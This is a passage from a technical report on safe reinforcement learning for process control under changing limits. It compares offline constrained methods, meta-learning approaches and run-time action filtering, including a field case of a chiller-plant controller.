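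GAS (Goal-Assisted Stitching) cuts recorded runs into training segments of every length, so a policy with 30 steps left can learn from any 30-step segment, not only from the ends of runs. It also samples the most rewarding examples at each cost level more often, because most recorded steps had very low cost and very low reward.

Two extra networks then estimate, for a given state and pair of targets, the highest reward achievable within the cost target and the cost incurred in achieving it. The policy takes both estimates as input, along with the state, the targets and the number of steps left. It learns by imitating recorded actions, with a high weight on those whose reward exceeded the estimate and no weight on those where the estimated cost exceeds the target.

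A lucky outcome must not determine the estimate of the best reward. Suppose 99 segments from a state earned 10 and one lucky segment earned 20. Taking the maximum would give an estimate of 20. GAS instead uses expectile regression, a form of averaging that weights errors above the estimate more heavily than errors below it. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the estimate is 10.8, and with 0.99 and 0.01, it is 15. In the experiments, GAS exceeded its budget on a drone task with the 0.99 setting but worked well with settings from 0.6 to 0.9.

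GAS is also less sensitive to a badly chosen reward target, because training pairs each segment with a range of targets. With the budget at 20% of the maximum cost, it stayed safe as the target rose, while a version trained without this pairing was safe only within a narrow range of targets. This is useful on a plant, where an operator who enters a new budget is unlikely to know which reward target suits it.

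Liu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that GAS's stitching only selects good segments from safe data and doesn't build new safe runs by combining safe and unsafe ones.

### Switching between policies

Constraint-adaptive policy switching (CAPS) needs no reward target. In *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024) train two critics on the log. Q_r predicts reward ignoring cost, and Q_c predicts cost ignoring reward. From these they derive one policy that maximises only reward, one that minimises only cost, and optionally some in between that maximise Q_r − λQ_c for different fixed values of λ. The policies share most of one network.

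At each step, every policy proposes an action, and the controller chooses among them:

1. **Filter.** Keep the actions for which the cost so far plus the predicted further cost is within the budget.
2. **Select.** Of those, take the action with the highest predicted reward.
3. **Fall back.** If no action passes the filter, take the one with the lowest predicted cost.

Suppose three policies control the tank. The budget for the run is 20 and the cost so far is 12.

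| Proposed action | Predicted further cost | Expected total cost | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| High heat | 11 | 23 | 50 |
| Medium heat | 7 | 19 | 42 |
| Low heat | 3 | 15 | 30 |

High heat fails the filter, so the controller chooses medium heat, which has a higher reward than low heat. If the operator cuts the budget to 16, only low heat passes. At 14, nothing passes, so the controller falls back on low heat, the action with the lowest expected total. That total is 15, one over the budget.

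The predicted cost of an action assumes that the controller will be as cautious as possible afterwards. The filter therefore checks whether the budget can still be met, and lets the controller use most of it early. The predicted reward instead assumes that the controller will ignore cost afterwards, so the figure of 42 is probably too high.

Even with perfect critics, the filter can let the total cost exceed the limit when the plant is unpredictable. Suppose the 7 for medium heat is the average of two equally likely minimum further costs: 2 if a disturbance ends and 12 if it persists. The controller has 8 left in its budget. If the disturbance ends, it can use all 8 in pursuit of reward. If the disturbance persists, it incurs 12. The average is 10, which makes the expected total 22, although medium heat passed the filter.

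Chemingui and colleagues prove that the expected further cost is at most

max(lowest achievable cost, remaining budget) + (steps left) × ε

where ε is the largest difference, over the possible outcomes of any one step, in the lowest cost still achievable. It's 0 on a deterministic plant and at least 10 in the example. The theorem assumes a perfect cost critic.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* also removes actions whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget. For unpredictable systems, it replaces the exact remaining budget with another quantity. In the example, the controller has 1 to spare (8 − 7). Budgets of 3 when the disturbance passes and 13 when it persists would average exactly 8.

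Chemingui and colleagues also tried critics that predicted each policy's own future cost, but these made the controller too cautious. The critics often predicted that every action would break the budget, so the controller kept falling back on the lowest-cost one.

### Results at each budget

CAPS stayed within budget on 34 of 38 simulated tasks when trained with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never uses a critic to evaluate unrecorded actions. It stayed within budget on 30 when trained with SAC+BC, an ordinary algorithm with a penalty for departing from recorded actions. CDT stayed within budget on 19. All versions of CAPS in the comparison had only two policies, because four or eight added little.

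These counts use the average over three budgets, which can hide a failure at the tightest. A policy with a cost of 12 at a budget of 10, 16 at a budget of 20 and 20 at a budget of 40 averages 0.83 times the budget and counts as safe. Chemingui and colleagues also report the number of safe tasks at each budget. The larger figure in each pair is for the more difficult Safety-Gymnasium tasks:

| Budget | CAPS (IQL) | CAPS (SAC+BC) | CDT |
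|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 10 | 18 of 38 | 15 of 38 | 11 of 38 |
| 10 or 20 | 28 of 38 | 24 of 38 | 16 of 38 |
| 15 or 30 | 31 of 38 | 29 of 38 | 19 of 38 |
| 20 or 40 | 33 of 38 | 32 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| 30 or 60 | 33 of 38 | 34 of 38 | 22 of 38 |
| 40 or 80 | 33 of 38 | 35 of 38 | 25 of 38 |

At the tightest budget, CAPS fails on more than half of the tasks. Chemingui and colleagues consider this reasonable because the benchmark's designers had higher budgets in mind, but that is little help to an operator who wants almost no violations.

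The GAS experiments separate tight budgets (10%, 20% and 30% of each task's maximum cost) from loose ones (70%, 80% and 90%). The table gives averages over eight tasks, with cost as a multiple of the budget:

| Method | Cost, tight | Reward, tight | Cost, loose | Reward, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1.12 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| CAPS | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| GAS | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

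CDT is safe on average at loose budgets but not at tight ones. With four further tasks included, making 12 in total, CDT exceeded the tight budgets on 8, CAPS on 4 and GAS on none. In a sweep of budgets from 10% to 90% of the maximum cost, CDT's violations were mostly below 30%, and at looser budgets it earned less reward than it could have. GAS performed best of the three in these tests, but Liu, Li and colleagues chose the tasks, and a budget of 10% of the maximum cost is still far from zero.

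RCDT is harder to compare because Bai and colleagues tested it in separate experiments and left out four of the tasks used for CAPS. In those four tasks a robot has to press buttons, and CDT had failed on all of them. On the 34 tasks that both papers cover, CAPS (IQL) was safe on 30 and RCDT on 29, judged by averages over the same budgets. RCDT earned more reward on most of the 34.

*CORMA* compares methods for meeting several budgets at once on ten tasks with two or three budgets each, such as one for collisions and others for driving too fast or too slowly. CORMA met every budget on all ten tasks, CAPS on seven, and a version of CDT with one cost target per budget on one. CORMA trains a separate network for each budget to estimate the reward achievable within it, and another network weights these estimates to produce a single reward target. In a drone task, CORMA also met all three budgets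 when they were set to combinations far from those in the data.

### When the log never goes near the new limit

All these methods depend on coverage, meaning how well the log represents the states, actions and results that the policy will need. Suppose the tank's limit drops to 70 after two years at 80, during which its operators always heated it at full power from cold and then held it just below 80.

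The engineer can recalculate the cost of every recorded step with the new limit, but that doesn't add any safe runs to the data. Starting cold, the tank passes 70 at the twelfth step and stays above it, so each 100-step run has 89 violations. If a CDT is asked for zero violations, its data contains no run with that result. CAPS has a similar problem, because its most cautious policy can only be as cautious as the recorded actions allow.

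The log contains temperatures near 70 degrees because the tank passes through them at every start. But at 70 degrees the heater was always at full power, and the next temperature was always 73. To hold the tank at 70, the policy must set the power to 0.7, which no operator ever did at that temperature. A linear model fitted to the log would predict the effect of that setting correctly because the tank is linear. A correct prediction isn't guaranteed with a neural network, or on a real plant that behaves differently at lower temperatures.

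A looser limit is easier to handle than a tighter one. If the limit rises from 80 to 90, the recorded behaviour is still safe, and a policy that keeps copying it loses only some profit. Under a tighter limit, the recorded behaviour violates the constraint, so the policy has to operate outside the region the data cover to comply.

Tighter budgets are harder for a related reason. Liu and colleagues compare the best reward among recorded runs within the budget with the best reward among those at or above it. When the unsafe runs have the higher reward, a policy that maximizes reward will exceed the budget. They conjecture that the problem gets harder as this gap widens, and their experiments support the conjecture. Cutting the budget moves runs from the safe group to the unsafe group, so the gap can only widen or stay the same.

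Published tests on reduced datasets don't show clearly how controllers handle a tightened limit. Bai and colleagues discarded the 40% of runs with the highest reward in five locomotion tasks. RCDT stayed within its cost limit on all five, although its reward on a hopping-robot task fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while CDT exceeded its limit on one. High reward and high cost tend to go together in these datasets, so this probably removed many risky runs and left the cautious ones. Testing a tightened limit would require removing the cautious runs instead.

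Before training, an engineer can check whether the recorded data covers a proposed limit by recalculating the costs for that limit, plotting each run's total cost and reward, and looking for runs that meet the budget. If only a few do, their good results may be luck. If none do, the operator's software should reject the request or hand control to something else. Plotting the recorded actions against temperature near the new limit would also have exposed the problem with the tank's heater.

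Old logs may include periods when operators temporarily tightened a limit, as they did on the refinery column. These periods show how the plant behaves in the region a tighter limit requires, so they are worth sampling more often in training. If the log has none, someone has to run the plant in that region. A few supervised shifts with the tank held at 75 and then at 70 would supply the missing heater settings.

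## Meta-learning for plants that change

A controller trained on the right limits can still fail because the plant has changed. The feed may get heavier, or maintenance may install a stronger heater. Meta-learning means training on many related tasks so that the controller adapts quickly to a new one. In process control, each task is usually a different version of the plant.

Let g be the heated tank's gain, the number of degrees that one step at full power adds. In most of the examples so far, g was 10. With g as a variable, the rule for an upper limit b becomes

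u = clip((b − 0.9x)/g, 0, 1)

The controller has to get the limit b and the gain g in different ways. An operator sets the limit, so the plant software can pass it to the policy. The controller can work out the gain from measurements. If the tank goes from 78 to 76.3 degrees with the heater at 0.61, then g = (76.3 − 70.2)/0.61 = 10. The controller can't calculate the limit this way, because the tank responds to the heater in the same way whether the limit is 80 or 70.

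In an earlier example, a policy that saw only the temperature and had to be safe for every gain from 8 to 16 settled 4.5 degrees below its limit. A policy with memory can do better. At 78 degrees with a limit of 80, it first chooses a power of 0.61, which would be safe at a gain of 16. The tank cools to 76.3 degrees. From this the policy can infer that the gain is 10, and the tank reaches 80 degrees two steps later.

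Training such a policy requires only a small change to the training loop used for randomized limits. The program draws both b and g at random for each run, passes b to the policy, and withholds g. The policy also receives its past temperatures and heater powers, or a summary of them. Meta-learning methods differ mainly in where they store what they learn about the current plant.

### A memory of the process

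A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from one step to the next:

z(new) = f(z(old), measurements)

The controller chooses its action from the measurements and an internal state z, which it updates during each run. In training, the program draws a new plant for each run, resets z to zero, and adjusts the controller's weights to improve the average score. Different plants need different actions, and only z can carry information about which plant is being controlled, so training makes z encode the plant's behaviour. On the real plant, the weights stay fixed and only z changes.

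*Meta-Reinforcement Learning for the Tuning of PI Controllers* (McClement, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) applies this to the most common controller in industry, the PI controller, which is a PID controller without the rate-of-change term. Every 2.75 time units, the network adjusts the two parameters that set how strongly the PI controller reacts to the current error and to the accumulated error, instead of operating the valve itself.

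Each simulated process had a gain and a time constant (a measure of how slowly the output responds) drawn uniformly between 0.25 and 1, and a delay drawn uniformly between zero and one time constant. The setpoint switched between 1 and −1 every 11 time units. Training used 750,000 simulated runs. The critic received the true gain, time constant and delay, which made its predictions more accurate. The plant runs without the critic, so it doesn't need to supply these values.

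After tuning, the mean squared deviation from the ideal response to a setpoint change was 0.0004 on the best process and 0.03 on the worst. On fast, high-gain processes, the parameters came within 10% of their final values after one setpoint change. The slowest case took 13 changes, about 140 time units, although its response was reasonable after the first.

The network also adapted when the process changed. When the time constant rose from 0.4 to 1.0, the error was 0.006 with continued tuning and 0.0673 with the old parameters. By the paper's figures, this is an 11-fold improvement, though the paper calls it 100-fold. When the gain doubled, the error was 0.0032 with continued tuning and 0.0290 with the old parameters.

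McClement and colleagues then examined the hidden state, which has 100 numbers. Two combinations of these numbers accounted for 98% of the variation between processes, and they corresponded to the gain and the time constant. The starting value of all zeros corresponded to a high gain, so the network began with small adjustments, which is the cautious choice on an unfamiliar process.

They also tried the network on a simulated water tank that was nonlinear and much slower than anything in training. An engineer had to roughly estimate the tank's gain and time constant to scale the measurements to the training range, but the gain estimate could be off by a factor of two. The parameters nearly converged in about four minutes. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Control of Second Order Systems* (McClement, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to full PID controllers and to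 processes with two time constants.

Neither study varied a limit. The PI network receives the current error, the accumulated error and its two tuning parameters, and its training objective penalises only setpoint error and changes to those parameters. An operator could lower the maximum temperature of such a loop only by lowering the setpoint. The temperature could still cross the limit before settling, because training penalises an overshoot no more than an equal shortfall.

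These results also depend on the setpoint changes, because a plant held steady provides little information about its dynamics. The heated tank settles at 100u, and so does a tank that loses a fifth of its excess heat per step and gains 20 degrees per step at full power. Both hold 80 at a power of 0.8, so steady running can't distinguish them. If the operator raises the limit to 81, a policy based on the original tank sets the power to 0.9, which heats the other tank to 82, above the limit.

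Logged data can replace some of the simulated variety. In *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) learned a controller from historical records of a process running in several modes, such as different feeds or setpoints, with a hidden variable to distinguish the modes. They tested it on a simulated stirred-tank reactor and a bioreactor. Such a variable could capture operators' habits, such as running cooler on one feed, but it would not respond to a new limit that an operator types in.

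### Starting weights that adapt quickly

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) stores what it learns about the plant in the weights. Training looks for starting weights from which a few gradient steps produce a good controller:

1. The program takes the shared starting weights and collects data on one simulated plant.
2. It takes one or a few gradient steps on that data, as it would on the real plant.
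3. It measures the loss of the adjusted controller on the same plant.
4. It changes the shared starting weights to reduce this final loss, averaged over many plants.

Good starting weights in this sense need not be the best weights on average. Suppose a controller has a single weight w. On plant A the loss is w², and on plant B it is 4(w − 1)². Ordinary training on both plants gives w = 0.8. With a step size of 0.1, one gradient step removes 20% of the error in w on A but 80% on B. MAML therefore starts close to the best weight for A, at w = 0.2. After one step on each plant, the losses add up to 0.128, compared with 0.416 when starting from w = 0.8.

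*Model-Agnostic Meta Learning for Differentiable MPC* (2026) uses MAML to tune a model predictive controller, and reports that the controller adapted to new reference trajectories on hardware with much less computation. The paper varies the trajectories but not the limits. Combining MAML with MPC should also suit changing limits, because the optimiser still takes the limits as inputs.

Gradient steps are riskier for a neural policy, which chooses actions without an optimiser. The data for these steps come from running the unadapted controller on the plant. A step that is too large can make the controller worse, and further training can erase what it learned before.

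### Learning from a growing history

In-context reinforcement learning keeps the weights fixed and gives the policy, usually a transformer, a record of the states, actions, rewards and costs from its past runs on the current task. Recurrent policies also adapt without changing their weights, so the distinction isn't sharp, but a transformer can attend to the record directly, while a recurrent network has to compress it into z.

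There are two main ways to train such a policy. Algorithm distillation records the learning histories of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and trains the transformer to predict each next action in them, so the transformer learns to imitate the improvement as well as the final behaviour. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* uses this method. Reinforcement pretraining instead trains the network to maximize its total reward over many runs on the same task, so it benefits from exploring early and using the results later.

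### SCARED

Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, introduced SCARED, which applies reinforcement pretraining to tasks with a cost budget. The aim is to maximize total reward over K successive runs on a new task while keeping the expected cost of every run within the budget d, including the early runs, when the policy is still exploring.

The standard Lagrangian method would need a separate multiplier for each run. The engineer would have to fix the number of runs, K, before training. If the training sequences were shorter than K, the multipliers for later runs would get fewer updates. Moeini and colleagues found this unstable.

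A single multiplier on the summed excess has other problems. Suppose the budget is 10 and three runs cost 16, 11 and 6. The excesses are 6, 1 and −4, which add up to only 3, so the last run offsets most of the violation in the first two. The penalty also keeps pushing down the cost of the last run, which is already within budget.

SCARED uses one multiplier but counts only the runs that exceed the budget. With g_k for the expected cost of run k minus the budget, the policy maximises

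total reward − λ(max(0, g₁) + … + max(0, g_K))

and the multiplier changes to

max(0, λ + η × largest g_k)

In the example, the penalty is 7λ and the worst run, with its excess of 6, determines how much λ rises.

This also helps when several budgets share one multiplier. In the earlier example with a best reward of 20√d, budgets of 25 and 100 needed multipliers of 2 and 1. Under SCARED's objective, any λ above 2 makes the policy's cost match either budget. The objective penalizes only cost above the budget, so the policy uses the whole budget and stops there, because each further unit of cost would add less reward than penalty.

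The policy receives the remaining budget as an input, as in the constrained decision transformer. Training draws a new budget for each sequence of runs, from 1 to 15 in a grid-world task and from 10 to 50 in simulated robot tasks.

The implementation adjusts λ using the highest observed cost instead of the expected cost, which probably makes the policy more cautious than the objective requires. Suppose each of 20 runs costs 8 or 12 with equal probability. The expected cost meets a budget of 10, but the highest observed cost is almost always 12, so λ keeps rising.

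Moeini and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal within the budget exactly when it is a fixed point of these updates with a suitable multiplier. They assume that reward and cost are bounded and vary continuously with the policy, that some policy solves the problem, and that the Lagrangian form has the same best value as the original problem. They also assume that each policy update finds an exact optimum. They don't prove that training reaches a fixed point. The result also doesn't guarantee that the policy will stay within the budget on an unseen task, because training can only optimise over the training tasks.

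### How SCARED performed on unseen tasks

The grid world is a 9 × 9 map with a goal and obstacles, such as 25 of them. The policy observes only its own position, so it finds an obstacle by stepping on it, which incurs a penalty of 1. The obstacles and goals were mostly near the centre of the map in training and mostly near the edges in testing. Two simulated robots had a similar task. Two others had to run at speeds that were left out of training but lay within the same range as the trained speeds.

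In all these tasks, SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell over successive runs without any change to the weights. Moeini and colleagues compared it with MAML plus a cost penalty and with SafeMeta, a gradient-based method for safe adaptation. MAML did not become both safe and effective in any task. SafeMeta earned more reward in the speed tasks but did not reduce its violations. An algorithm-distillation policy did fairly well in the grid world and worse on the robots.

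SCARED was also the only method that responded consistently to the budget. Across 100 test budgets per task, larger budgets led to more reward, and nearly all runs stayed within budget. The test budgets ran from 1 to 10 in the grid world and from 10 to 50 for the obstacle robot, both within the training ranges. The test therefore shows that SCARED can interpolate between budgets on new maps, but gives little evidence of how it would handle budgets tighter than any in training.

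The comparison with the gradient-based methods favours SCARED in network size. Their networks had about 205,000 weights, which the paper calls comparable to SCARED, but elsewhere it gives SCARED about 6 million. The maps also give an advantage to methods that can remember where earlier collisions happened, which the gradient-based methods can do only indirectly, through their weights. A few gradient steps might work better on a plant where only a gain and a time constant change.

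*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that SCARED never checks an action against the remaining budget, so the policy may choose an action whose predicted cost is too high, especially on an unfamiliar task. The paper filters actions using a deliberately pessimistic cost prediction, again without changing the weights.

### Finding a limit by breaking it

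In one sense, SCARED shows that meta-learning lets a controller respect limits it never trained on. Its policy learned to avoid obstacles in new places on the test maps, but it located them by colliding with them.

Suppose the tank has a temperature limit somewhere between 60 and 90. The controller isn't told the limit and receives only a cost of 1 whenever the temperature is too high. If the limit is 70 and the controller starts at 60 and raises the temperature one degree at a time, it makes ten safe increases and then crosses the limit at 71. If it instead tries the midpoint of the remaining range each time, it finds the limit to within a degree in five trials, but three of them are violations, the first at 75. Without any violation, the controller can learn only that the limit is no lower than the hottest temperature it has tried.

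Meta-learning can shorten this search by teaching the policy which limits are likely. If every training limit was either 70 or 80, the policy can identify the current limit by visiting 75 once, which is a violation only when the limit is 70. If the limit were 65, the policy would wrongly infer 70, because training gave it no reason to consider 65.

A more informative signal, such as the distance to the limit at every step, would let the controller avoid the violations, because one reading would reveal b. However, the software would need b to calculate that distance, so it could pass b to the policy directly.

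A new kind of limit is even harder to learn from trials. The energy quota of 60 per 100 steps produces no cost signal until the tank has used it up, and the policy would then have to connect that signal with dozens of earlier actions. SCARED's tests include no similar limit. On a plant, therefore, either someone has to specify the limit or the trials have to be harmless.

### Making the trials harmless

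In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) start from a policy that is safe on every task and gradually move away from it. In simulation, they sample many tasks, discard near-duplicates, and train a near-optimal policy for each remaining task. They also train one cautious policy that satisfies the constraint on all of them. For the tank with an unknown gain, the cautious policy assumes a gain of 16.

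On the real system, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It runs the cautious policy and checks that the reward and cost match what the simulation predicted for the most promising candidate task.
2. If they match, it mixes in the candidate's policy. At the start of each run, it picks the candidate with probability α and the cautious policy otherwise.
3. As the results continue to match, it raises α towards 1.
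4. If they stop matching, it discards the candidate, returns to the cautious policy and tries the next one.

The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every mixture satisfies the constraint and the algorithm ends with a near-optimal policy. Ni and Kamgarpour also prove that no algorithm can do this with substantially fewer trials in the worst case. The number of trials grows with the number of distinct tasks, so the simulated training helps little when many independent properties vary over wide ranges.

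The guarantee holds only on average over runs, so a single run can still violate the constraint. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, which limits the safety margin to at most 100, and a cautious policy has a margin of 50. Ignoring small correction terms, the first mixture uses α = 0.2, so one run in five follows a candidate policy never tried on the plant and may violate the constraint throughout.

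The trials also take a long time. With 10,000 planned runs and a 5% allowance for failure, the formula requires about 1,700 runs of the cautious policy before that first mixture. A margin of 5 would require a hundred times as many. In the published test, a 7 × 7 grid world, the method learned faster than other safe methods.

The approach requires a single policy that is safe on every task. If the unknown limit is between 60 and 90, holding the tank at 60 is such a policy. With the minimum heater setting of 0.8 from the earlier example, no such policy exists.

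In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) aim for safety at every step instead. They train a critic to predict the probability of never crossing the limit, given the state and the current belief about the task. Suppose the tank is at 75 with a limit of 80, and the gain is equally likely to be 10 or 16. Full power leads to 77.5 in one case and 83.5 in the other, so the probability of staying safe is at most 0.5. Once the measurements have ruled out a gain of 16, full power is safe. If the predicted probability for an action is too low, a second policy, trained only for safety, replaces the action.

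Li and colleagues tested this on a simulated running robot. In one task, the robot had to reach a target speed between 0 and 3 without exceeding 1.5, and it had to learn both the target and the reason for slowing down from experience. It trained on 100 targets and was tested on 30 others. The method kept violations near zero, while an ordinary meta-learning method with a Lagrange multiplier did not. But the speed limit was the same in every training and test run, so the result is better evidence of safe adaptation to a new goal than to a new limit. Li and colleagues left out the gradient-based safe methods because they couldn't get them to work well within the same number of simulated steps.

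### Changes during a run

The guarantees above assume that the task stays the same while the controller adapts. On a plant, the task may change at any time, which makes old measurements misleading.

Suppose the policy has correctly inferred that the tank's heater has a gain of 8, and then maintenance replaces the heater with one whose gain is 10. At 80 degrees the policy still chooses full power, and the tank goes to 82. A policy that relies only on the latest step corrects itself immediately, while one that averages its last 20 estimates keeps the tank above the limit for about 20 steps. But if the measurements are noisy, the latest step alone gives an unreliable estimate. McClement and colleagues sped up adaptation by shrinking the hidden state by 1% at each update, which did not noticeably affect performance. The opposite change, from 10 to 8, only leaves the tank about two degrees below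 the limit, which reduces profit.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tries to tighten constraints before conditions change. The method predicts the coming conditions and compares how fast they will change with how fast the controller has recovered from recent changes. If the controller seems too slow, the method tightens the constraints. It also divides the remaining cost budget by the number of steps left. With 10 units left for 50 steps, each step is allowed a cost of 0.2, and a high predicted risk or a slow controller lowers this allowance.

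In simulated motorway merging, this gave an average of 1.55 violations, compared with 4.76 for fixed constraints and 165 for no constraints. The rewards were 110, 119 and 178, respectively. The program read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so the experiment did not test the hard part, inferring them from measurements. Tomashevskiy notes that the method can fail if conditions change abruptly in a way the predictor has not seen.

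Adapting a controller's weights to the current plant can also undo safe behaviour that the controller will need again. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) lists the states where some action is unsafe and calculates a range for each weight. As long as every weight stays within its range, the policy is certain to choose a safe action in all of those states. After every gradient step, the method moves any weight that has left its range back to the edge. In two grid worlds, the adapted policies remained safe on the original task, while policies adapted with a method that only discouraged large weight changes lost some of their safe behaviour.

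The certificate covers only the original task, so it doesn't show that the adapted policy is safe on the changed plant. It also covers only the limits in force when the engineer made the list. For a policy that takes its limit as an input, the list would have to include every limit value an operator might enter, along with every state. A continuous process would first need a grid fine enough to represent its states and limits.

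## Applying the limits when the action is chosen

The policies described so far learn during training how to act under each limit. A controller can instead apply the limits outside its networks. Its critics predict how each possible action would affect the constrained variables, and ordinary software discards every action predicted to break a current limit. An operator can therefore change a limit without changing the networks.

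Suppose a network has learned that the heated tank's temperature goes from x to 0.9x + 10u, where u is the heater power. At 75 degrees, the controller tries powers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and predicts temperatures from 67.5 to 77.5. If the limit is 80, every power keeps the tank within it, so the controller chooses full power. If the limit is 70, only 0, 0.1 and 0.2 do, so it chooses 0.2.

To apply a limit when choosing an action, the controller needs a critic that predicts the constrained variable itself, such as the highest temperature over the next few steps. A critic that predicts how many times the temperature will exceed 80 is no help when the limit changes to 70. CAPS also filters actions at run time, but its critics predict total cost, so an operator can change the cost budget but not the limit used to calculate the cost.

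With a predicted peak, the software can check any value of the limit, skip the check when an operator removes the limit, or check several limits together. This covers the first three degrees of novelty from the start of the report. A new kind of limit usually requires a new prediction. For example, a critic trained on peaks can't check a lower limit, because that requires a prediction of the lowest temperature. Engineers can often train the new output on the existing log, as long as the log includes the variable being limited.

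### The chiller-plant controller

The best-documented field case is from 2022. Engineers at DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems, built a controller for chiller plants, which produce the cold water that cools large buildings. Every five minutes, it used 50 measurements to choose 12 settings, such as water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps running. It had to stay within 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the measurements.

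As Luo and colleagues describe it, the controller goes through four steps each time:

1. It generates about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy all the limits on settings.
2. For each combination, ten neural networks predict the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes, and the highest or lowest value that each of the 24 constrained measurements will reach.
3. It discards any combination that fails one of the 24 checks. For an upper limit L, a combination passes if μ + σ ≤ L, where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation, or spread. For a lower limit, it subtracts the spread instead.
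4. From the remaining combinations, it chooses the one with the lowest predicted power use, again after adding the spread.

In 5% of cases, the controller skips the last step and picks at random, favouring combinations that might use little power. These exploratory choices must still pass the filter.

The ten networks have the same design but start from different random weights and receive the data in different orders. Where their outputs differ more, σ is larger and the controller keeps further from the limit.

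Suppose the supply water has an upper limit of 45°F, and the controller is comparing three candidates:

| Candidate | Average predicted peak | Spread | Peak plus spread | Predicted power, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmest water | 44.6°F | 0.9 | 45.5°F | 305 kW |
| Medium | 44.2°F | 0.5 | 44.7°F | 310 kW |
| Coldest water | 43.6°F | 0.4 | 44.0°F | 325 kW |

The first candidate fails because the networks' predictions differ too much, even though their average is below the limit, so the controller chooses the second. If the operator lowers the limit to 44.5°F, the second candidate fails too, and the controller, without retraining, chooses the third, which uses 15 kW.

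The margin protects less than it appears to, because the spread measures how much the networks' predictions differ, not how much the plant itself varies. With plenty of data, all ten networks may predict a peak very close to 44.2°F, while the weather moves the actual peak by a degree either way. If those variations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1°F, the water exceeds 45°F about 21% of the time.

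Searching many candidates adds to this risk. Warmer water usually takes less energy to produce, so the passing candidate that uses the least energy is more likely than average to have a peak that the networks underestimated.

### Why the engineers avoided a policy network

Luo and colleagues considered it difficult to build a policy network whose outputs would satisfy all these limits together. Training one would have required careful tuning of the weights on energy use and on each limit, and they found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people who run the buildings. A search doesn't require anyone to specify how many kilowatts to trade for a degree. The limits on settings also hold exactly, because the controller only considers combinations that satisfy them.

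Some of the limits were complicated. One upper bound on a temperature was a nested formula of minimums and maximums, involving several measurements and values that the facility manager might change. Software can recalculate such a bound at every step, but a policy that takes limits as inputs would also have to be trained on the values the bound could take.

This search takes a lot of computation, and the controller had to decide within a minute of receiving new measurements. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, there are about 10 million combinations. Luo and colleagues reduced this to about 100,000 by adding one setting at a time and dropping partial combinations that already broke a limit. A unit with 20 four-position valves would have about a trillion combinations before any pruning, so this kind of search doesn't scale easily.

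### Results at two sites

The engineers tested the controller on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. For three months at each site, it alternated day by day with Trane's rule-based controller. To make the comparison fair, they left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor conditions and cooling load.

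The learned controller used about 9% less energy than the rule-based controller at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the 9% figure for the campus. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand, so the savings over a typical plant's controls might be larger. The learned controller kept measurements within their limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based one. Savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment ran close to capacity and the controller had fewer actions to choose from.

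These trials are good evidence that a controller can filter actions against dozens of limits on a real plant and still save energy. They provide less evidence about how it handles new limits. Engineers relaxed several limits during the project, but the published results are averages over a whole trial, so they don't show how the controller behaved just after a change.

An earlier version ran in Google's data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report average energy savings of around 30%. Operators defined the safety limits, and the local control system checked each action again before carrying it out. The engineers began with a narrow operating range and planned to widen it, which is easy to do when the limits are outside the network.

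Not all newer deployments apply limits this way. The data-centre controller in Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran for 2,000 hours without a violation and saved 14% to 21% of cooling energy. Its temperature threshold is part of the training reward, however, so changing the threshold would require retraining.

### When no candidate passes

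Some of the limits at the chiller plants conflicted. Many depended on values that the facility manager chose, and certain combinations of these values left no permissible settings. When that happened, the controller handed the plant back to the rule-based system, as it also did after breaking a limit by more than a tolerated amount. The engineers then traced which limits conflicted and worked with Trane to fix them.

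They found other overly strict limits by comparing the learned controller's decisions with the rule-based system's. Several times, the rule-based system had chosen settings that the learned controller would also have chosen if its limits had allowed them. Facility managers had never had to write down their limits so precisely, and Luo and colleagues describe the process as error-prone.

Handing control to fixed rules makes sense when limits contradict each other, but it can be the wrong response when a limit suddenly drops. If the tank's limit drops from 80 to 70, for example, every candidate action fails at first, and rules written for a limit of 80 will hold the tank there. Either the rules must receive the new limit too, or the controller needs a better fallback, such as choosing the candidate with the smallest predicted violation, which here means switching the heater off.

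The controller in *Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control* (2026) generates whole sequences of actions and checks them against the current constraints. If none passes, it first refines the sequences a limited number of times, then continues with the sequence it chose earlier, and as a last resort takes the one with the smallest maximum violation. The paper describes these choices as heuristics without a guarantee. If a limit has just been lowered, the second fallback may violate the new one, because the earlier sequence was chosen under the old limit. For the tank, this fallback would keep the heater at 0.8.

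### Faults in the critics

The most serious fault Luo and colleagues found was that the critics' predictions often did not depend on the proposed action. The historical data came from the rule-based controller, which never changed many of the settings, so a network could predict the next 15 minutes well from the measurements alone. Such a critic is useless for choosing actions because it predicts the same peak for all 100,000 candidates, so either they all pass or they all fail.

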